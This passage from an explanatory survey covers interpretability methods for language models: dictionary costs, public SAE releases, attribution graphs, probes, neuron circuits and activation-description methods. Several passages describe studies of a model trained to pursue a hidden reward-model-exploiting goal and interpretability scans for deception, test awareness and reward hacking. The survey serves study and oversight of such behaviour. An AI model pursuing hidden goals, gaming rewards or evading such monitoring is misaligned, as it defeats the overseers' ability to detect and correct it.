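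Real training runs can be less than 50% efficient. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 entries. By the formula, this CLT has about 20 billion parameters. Training it on 300 million tokens should take about 20 H100 hours at 50% efficiency, but the run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU hours.

Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute, but a CLT needs far fewer features. However, CLTs need L times as much network capacity per GPU. Each GPU holds some of the features and computes their share of the output, and the GPUs then add up these shares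 over the network.

### Which models have public dictionaries?

The original Gemma Scope used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and stored about 20 petabytes of activations. Its SAEs covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B but only three layers of the 27B model.

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data for it and trained over a trillion parameters in total. Every size has SAEs and per-layer transcoders for all its layers, plus weakly causal crosscoders covering just four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Only the 270M and 1B models have CLTs.

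In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven models. The largest dense model, Qwen3.5-27B, has 64 layers, with 5,120-dimensional activations and about 82,000 SAE features per layer. One full set of SAEs for this model has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model itself. A CLT with the same number of features would have about 900 billion.

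The release also covers two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each layer of these models has many MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The residual stream still has one vector per token, so an SAE works as usual. Its size depends on the length of that vector, not the number of experts. The vector has 2,048 entries in both Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-1.7B, so a 32,000-feature SAE has the same number of parameters for either model. The Qwen team also trained SAEs with 128,000 features for the mixture-of-experts models to capture finer distinctions.

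As of autumn 2026, the largest model with public SAEs appears to be DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two SAEs for it in 2025, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. They can show which features are present, but two SAEs aren't enough to follow a computation through the whole model. Goodfire also trained an SAE on activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, but its account doesn't mention releasing it publicly.

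The largest dense model with public SAEs appears to be Llama 3.3 70B, whose SAEs Goodfire presented in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. In June 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries, also listed SAEs for Olmo 3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The largest model with public transcoders appears to be Gemma 3 27B.

Open models have grown much larger than this. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported the release of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times the size of DeepSeek R1 and 100 times the size of Gemma 3 27B.

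### Why rare concepts need larger dictionaries

A feature lowers the average training loss by the error it removes when active, multiplied by how often it is active. Suppose an SAE has room for one more feature. It could add a narrower version of a common feature, which is active on one token in 1,000 and removes a squared error of 0.1. Or it could add a feature for a rare concept, which is active on one token in a million and removes a squared error of 10. The first would lower the average loss by 0.0001 and the second by 0.00001. Training therefore favours the first, although the second removes 100 times as much error when it is active.

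As a dictionary grows, it eventually runs out of common features, which are more useful to learn, and starts learning rare ones. If concepts followed the same pattern as words, where the r-th most common has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r, including concepts ten times as rare would take ten times as many features. It would also take ten times as many tokens to provide the same number of examples of each concept, so training would need about 100 times as much compute. The 1/r pattern is only an assumption, but McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture.

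Larger models may add to the problem because they represent more concepts and finer distinctions. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful SAE on a small model, but that a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. A dictionary that works well for tracing a common grammatical pattern could be much too small for a trace involving an obscure chemical.

### Long prompts and reasoning traces

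The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the number of possible edges grows with its square. An edge has to run from an earlier layer to a later one, and from a token to itself or a later token. Roughly half of all ordered pairs of features meet each condition, so n active features have about n²/4 possible edges. With 100 active features per token, this gives:

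| Tokens | Active features | Possible edges |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 billion |
| 20,000 | 2 million | 1 trillion |

Computing all the edges takes one backward pass for each active feature. A longer prompt has more active features, and each pass covers more text, so a prompt 1,000 times as long takes about a million times as much computation. Ameisen and colleagues limit the computation on long prompts by stopping after a chosen number of the most influential nodes. They treat the rest as errors, which leaves more of the influence unexplained.

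Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token is a separate prediction. Suppose a model writes "56" halfway through its reasoning and later uses it in its answer. The graph for the answer can show that "56" influenced the answer. To find out why the model wrote "56", we need the graph for that earlier prediction. Attention doesn't let later tokens affect earlier features, so the two graphs can share the edges between those features, but each graph needs its own influence scores and pruning.

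A dictionary trained on ordinary text may also fit reasoning poorly. In DeepSeek R1, Goodfire found that the active features shifted strongly between the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer. It trained its SAEs for this model on reasoning text, which someone first has to generate or collect.

### Labelling and reading

With 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to explain each feature and 200 to test the explanation, the labelling pipeline of Paulo and colleagues processes 7,680 tokens per feature, or about 46 billion for the hypothetical model's 6 million features. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes and tests the explanations, labelling takes about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, nearly a quarter as many as training the CLT. Researchers can avoid most of this computation by labelling only the features in the graphs they want to read.

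Researchers also have to find the excerpts of text that activate each feature most strongly. CLT-Forge, the software library that Draye and colleagues built for training and analysing cross-layer transcoders, divides the features among GPUs, processes about 10 million tokens, and keeps only those excerpts. A feature active on one token in a million would have about ten examples in that much text, so rare features need a longer search as well as a larger dictionary.

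Reading is harder to speed up with more GPUs, because people still have to group each graph's features and test the resulting explanation.

### Using the hardware more efficiently

In ordinary data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the dictionary and processes different text. At four 32-bit numbers per parameter, each copy of the Llama CLT would need about 330 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80. CLT-Forge therefore gives each GPU a share of the features and adds up the GPUs' outputs. This reduces the memory needed on each GPU but not the total number of parameters.

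The library can also save time by decoding only the active features. For a dictionary with 32 times as many features as the activation has entries, like the one for Llama, this was faster than decoding every feature once fewer than about 100 were active. At that threshold, the two methods take the same time even though decoding only the active features needs about 1/650 of the multiplications, probably because it has to fetch vectors scattered across memory. The Llama CLT dropped below 100 active features a third of the way through training. McDougall and colleagues used similar methods to make computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

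Compressing the stored activations changes the calculation, whereas sharding and sparse decoding leave it essentially unchanged. CLT-Forge cut the stored data for Llama from about 20 terabytes to around 4 by rounding each number to 8 bits and compressing the result. Draye and colleagues report a compression factor of up to 3.6, which doesn't quite agree, since it would leave at least 5.6 terabytes. They also report that the rounding adds a 12.5% reconstruction error. If this is the ratio of the error's length to the activation's, the squared error is only 1.6% of the activation's squared length. If it is already a ratio of squared lengths, the error is about as large as that of Anthropic's best CLT for its 18-layer model.

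Starting a multi-layer dictionary from trained single-layer ones also saves time. McDougall and colleagues went through the layers in order, skipping features that closely resembled one already chosen from an earlier layer. They then gradually lowered the target number of active features. In the crosscoder they examined, the decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting directions, which suggests that much of the learning had already happened in single-layer training. But starting this way could also make it harder for the dictionary to find features that only make sense across several layers.

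### Decoder vectors with fewer entries

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced the number of parameters by letting each decoder vector use only a few entries of the activation. A random pattern chosen before training determines which entries each feature can use, and the encoder uses the same weights as the decoder. With 64 active features per token, the fraction of loss recovered at layer 12 of two models was:

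| Entries per decoder vector | Reduction in decoder values | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 293-fold | 0.828 | 0.608 |
| 30 | 68-fold | 0.894 | 0.707 |
| 102 | 20-fold | 0.919 | 0.758 |
| All 2,048 | None | 0.983 | 0.958 |

On Qwen, the smallest version kept 84% of the ordinary SAE's score, but most reconstructions score well on this scale. The smallest version's error was 76% as long as the activation, compared with 49% for the ordinary SAE. In squared length, it missed about 58% of the activation, compared with 24%.

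An ordinary SAE with only 240 features is an even simpler way to save parameters. It has the same number of decoder values as the 30-entry version with 16,384 features, but scored slightly higher on both Qwen (0.906) and Llama (0.767). Replacing the encoders with a slower search almost closed the gap, but reduced the speed from about 1.8 million tokens per second to 13,000.

The design also makes it harder for features to match the model's own directions. If the model spreads a concept evenly over all 2,048 entries, the cosine between that direction and a decoder vector with seven nonzero entries is at most √(7/2,048) ≈ 0.06. Several features together could still rebuild the direction, but no single node would represent the concept. In Pythia-70M, two language models rated the features of the seven-entry version as less coherent than those of an ordinary SAE (2.83 vs. 3.59 out of 5), while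 a version with 200 of 512 entries got about the same rating as the ordinary SAE. Mendoza-Smith tested only residual-stream SAEs on models of up to 3 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the method would work for transcoders or graphs.

### Fewer connections between layers

Most of a CLT's parameters are decoder vectors for later layers, so limiting how many layers each feature can write to makes the CLT much smaller. If features in the hypothetical model wrote to at most five layers, the CLT would have about 290 billion parameters instead of 1.55 trillion, but some repeated features would return.

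Ameisen and colleagues suggest that features could share linear transformations from one layer to the next instead of each having its own decoder vector for every later layer. One matrix between each pair of neighbouring layers would add only about 4 billion parameters to the 98 billion of per-layer transcoders. But all features would have to change in the same way from layer to layer, so one feature couldn't fade while another with a similar direction persisted. The researchers haven't tested whether this would keep most of the benefits of a CLT.

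A standard crosscoder has as many parameters as a separate SAE for each layer combined. The version by Demou and colleagues, which builds its vectors from shared components, was more accurate on Gemma 2 2B. This suggests that sharing parameters doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, though hiding layers during training may also have helped.

### Selected layers or subjects

Training dictionaries at only four of 60 layers cuts storage and training to about a fifteenth of what all 60 would need, which is the main attraction of Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders for larger models. However, the layers in between have no features. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, these crosscoders skip from layer 16 to layer 31. Ablating a feature at layer 16 can show that it affects one at layer 31, but not through which intermediate steps.

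Researchers can also restrict the training text to one domain. If a concept is 100 times as common in code as in general text, training on code gives 100 times as many examples for the same number of tokens. It also makes the SAE more likely to learn a feature for that concept. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an individual developer's project, trained SAEs for all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, each on 110 million tokens of code. The SAEs in Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens each.

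Further training on code seems to have made the SAEs worse at reconstructing the model's reasoning text. According to the project's documentation, one measure of reconstruction quality on that text fell 8.5% after 50 million tokens of code and 16% after 110 million, though these are one developer's own figures. Tracing how a model's reasoning leads to the code it writes would require SAEs that reconstruct both well.

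## What has tracing shown in large models, and how do other methods compare?

Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method together with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a set of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers treated each attribution graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model. They labelled the features and grouped them into supernodes before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

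### Recalling a fact in two steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features and also raise the logit for "Austin" directly. Other edges run straight from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features.

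The researchers tested the two-step route by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its original strength, a stronger intervention than ablation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model produced other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

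In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features, which they had found in the graph for a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Swapping in a place that wasn't a US state required a stronger intervention. The test shows that the model can use its features for a state to choose the capital, but not how much it relies on this route rather than the shortcut when no features are changed.

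Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on changes in the model's output, because changes in other features are weaker evidence. The intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically match the graph's direct edges.

### Planning a rhyme

The researchers also asked for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" included an important group of features at the line break, before the second line began. Features on the word "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features had positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme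 and features for meaning combining just before the last word.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They also suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a "rabbit" or "green" feature made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases.

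The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped set up the phrase "like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this part of the line too.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the CLT may lack features for some words. A graph can't distinguish between these explanations, so a graph without a plan is weak evidence that the model didn't plan.

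The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, based on their own judgement rather than a fixed test. They published successful cases and warn that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The case studies therefore show that the model can plan a rhyme or recall a fact in two steps, but not how often it does so.

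### Reading features and tracing paths

Researchers can also read features without tracing how they interact. One of the case studies shows what each approach contributes, using a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model's training data included fictional documents in which reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

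Lindsey and colleagues trained a 10-million-feature CLT on this model and found a feature for these flaws. It was active in all 100 short chats they tested, but in only one when they presented the same questions and statements without the chat format. This suggests the model represents the flaws whenever it acts as an assistant, but not that the representation affects its answers.

The graphs helped to show how the model came to add a verse about its own poem in one chat. Features for the chat format activated several features related to the flaws, and these combined with poetry features to activate features for adding to a finished text. Suppressing the flaw features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

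When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The flaw features had only a weak effect on this answer, and ordinary recipe features promoted "chocolate" more strongly. Training seems to have given the model a separate habit of recommending chocolate. Someone who looked only at which features were active could easily have attributed the whole answer to the hidden goal. Suppressing the flaw features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

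In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles in its alignment assessment. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For its welfare assessment, Anthropic also examined emotion-related features when the model had difficulty with its reasoning.

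Anthropic relied on reading features in at least part of its work on Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the model's system card, describes an SAE trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass", and Anthropic used gradients to find the ones that affected the output. A companion page, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's later training and checked them for features related to deception, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

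Scanning many transcripts with a single SAE takes little effort, whereas each attribution graph covers one prediction and takes a person time to read. But the scan can't show which earlier features caused a "deception" feature to activate. It also depends heavily on the feature's label, which can be wrong, as Ma and colleagues found for supposed reasoning features.

### Detecting a concept that researchers already know

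A simpler method may work better than an SAE for detecting a particular concept. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAE features with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained directly on activations with labelled examples. The task was to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data.

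The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded useful information.

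The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, although Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later that year. The team also found one advantage of SAEs, which was that each classifier used only a few features. The researchers could therefore see when a classifier relied on accidental patterns in the dataset, and they removed those patterns.

Peng, Movva and colleagues replied to results like these in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. An SAE learns its features without labels and can suggest concepts nobody had thought to test. The rhyming couplet supports this argument, because the researchers expected improvisation and discovered the plan in the graph. Once they suspected a plan, they could have trained a probe for "rabbit"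 at the line break. The argument therefore supports using SAEs to generate hypotheses, but DeepMind's result still counts against using them as detectors.

### Tracing neurons instead of features

An SAE may also be unnecessary for discovering a circuit. Arora and colleagues chose their roughly 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. With RelP, circuits of neurons needed about as many nodes as circuits of SAE features to reach the same faithfulness. The SAE circuits could also include error nodes, which neurons don't need because they reconstruct the MLP block's output exactly.

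RelP multiplies a neuron's activation by its estimated effect on the output. It uses fixed multipliers so that these contributions add up to the output. For example, Llama's MLP blocks use the function x · s(x), where s(x) is between 0 and 1 and increases with x. At x = 2, s(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope there is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient would attribute 2 × 1.09 = 2.18 to it, more than the whole output. RelP keeps s(x) fixed at 0.88 and attributes 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. When the model multiplies two values, RelP attributes half of the product to each. If the values are 3 and 4, each gets 6.

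The method also worked without matched pairs such as "The parent" and "The parents", which makes it easier to use on ordinary text. Edges were harder to simplify than nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for anyone to read directly, even if every neuron has a clear label.

They then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The method found 257 neurons with high scores, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction, usually in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name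 capitals of other states.

In a larger test of 50 questions about state capitals, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. A single neuron can therefore have a consistent and understandable role.

Some of the labels are less convincing. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Polysemanticity may still make many neurons hard to label. Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions also favours ones that are easy to interpret. The agreement with the Claude study is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the other 234 neurons fit the same explanation.

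Neuron circuits don't require training dictionaries or holding them in memory. The neurons still need labels, and Arora and colleagues used descriptions that an earlier project had generated with language models. Their implementation also computes gradients one at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently. Like an attribution graph, a neuron circuit takes the attention weights as given.

### Models with sparse weights

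Another approach is to train a model whose own neurons have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while maintaining its performance.

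One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double from single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit therefore explains where the head attends as well as what it copies. Across the researchers' tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

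The main drawback is that a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model with the same abilities. The researchers also struggled to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. And a circuit in a sparse model doesn't explain the models people already use. In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained sparse models to match an existing model's activations, but as with a transcoder, the sparse model may compute its results differently from the original.

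Draye and colleagues' sparse attention is a less drastic version of this idea, but the MLP blocks still need transcoders or some other explanation.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and breaks its weights, rather than its activations, into simpler parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed it further in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which writes each weight matrix as a sum:

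W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each component reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. Many different sets of components sum to the same matrix, so the method trains for a set in which only a few components matter for any one input. A small network estimates each component's importance for the current input. The method then weakens the unimportant components by random amounts and penalises any change this causes in the model's output.

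Suppose a matrix holds one component for French grammar and another for chemistry. On a French sentence about the weather, the method should be able to weaken the chemistry component by any amount without affecting the output. The method uses random amounts because removing a component completely might happen to cancel some other change, which would make the component seem unnecessary when it isn't.

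Parameter decomposition shows which parts of the model's own weights a computation uses. Unlike a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), it can't replace two steps with a one-step lookup table, because the components of the second block have to add up to that block's actual weights. It can decompose attention matrices as well as MLP blocks.

But a list of active components doesn't explain how they work together, and someone still has to label them. Training also has to estimate the importance of every component on every input and run the model repeatedly with altered weights. The two 2025 papers tested the method mainly on small artificial networks, where the researchers knew what the right components should be, so these experiments don't show whether it is practical for large language models.

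### Describing an activation in words

The simplest way to get an explanation in words is to ask the model, but its answer can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had calculated 36 + 59 by adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found a different method in the attribution graph. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two.

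Natural language autoencoders translate the activations themselves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If h is the original activation and ĥ(z) is the version rebuilt from the description z, training minimises

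L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

This resembles an SAE, except that the activation passes through a paragraph of text instead of a list of feature strengths.

This formula doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two models could invent a private code. To discourage this, the researchers began by training both models on ordinary summaries, then penalised the first model if its writing drifted too far. The finished autoencoders had an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4.

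The researchers repeated the rhyming test on Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions of the text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The result still supports the finding that the model plans rhymes, and the test doesn't depend on a CLT.

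Descriptions can also point to causes outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, including attribution graphs, steering and inspection of training data.

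These checks are necessary because the descriptions sometimes contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually more reliable than the specifics, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Even an accurate description covers only one activation and doesn't show which earlier activations produced that activation or how later layers use it.

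The method also takes a lot of compute. The model that writes descriptions is the same size as the model under study, and the model that reads them has a copy of the studied model's layers up to the chosen one. For the hypothetical 48-billion-parameter model with 60 layers, an autoencoder for layer 40 would have about 48 + 32 = 80 billion parameters. It would then have to generate a new paragraph for every activation someone wanted to read.

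The Jacobian lens is much simpler and produces single words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in an activation affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

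Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's own conversion from the final layer to logits gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Because J_ℓ is an average, these scores describe a general tendency and leave out how the model uses the activation in the current text. An edge between SAE features uses the Jacobian for one prompt, so it describes an effect in that context.

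In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the highest-scoring words included "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine" and later "seven". Neither number appeared in the sentence. This looks like a trace of the calculation, but the order alone doesn't show that the representation of "nine" led to the representation of "seven". Testing that would require intervening on "nine".

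The researchers intervened on these directions to test whether they affect the model's output. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the direction for its choice with the direction for another item, such as soccer with rugby. The new item reached the model's top five predictions in 88% of trials.

They also split the model's representation of each concept into two parts, one made from at most 16 of the lens's directions and one containing the rest. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest with changes of the same size. Some advantage was expected because the researchers chose the lens's directions for their effect on the model's words, but the size of the difference still shows that a small part of an activation can have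 a large effect. The part that a few of these directions can rebuild never exceeded 10% of an activation's variance, so an SAE with an FVU of 0.1 could in principle miss all of it.

The lens takes much less memory to store than the CLT. For the hypothetical model, its 60 matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 entries would hold about 4 billion numbers, compared with 1.55 trillion parameters for the CLT. Calculating the matrices exactly would take one backward pass per entry of the final activation for each prompt, or about 8 million passes in total, but researchers only have to do this once.

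The lens gives mostly unreadable results in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form can't represent a concept that takes more than one token to write. It also leaves out most of the processing that the model never puts into words. For example, the model could continue a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing among the highest-scoring words, though the word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. An attribution graph could include a feature for the past tense in both cases, if its dictionary had learned one.
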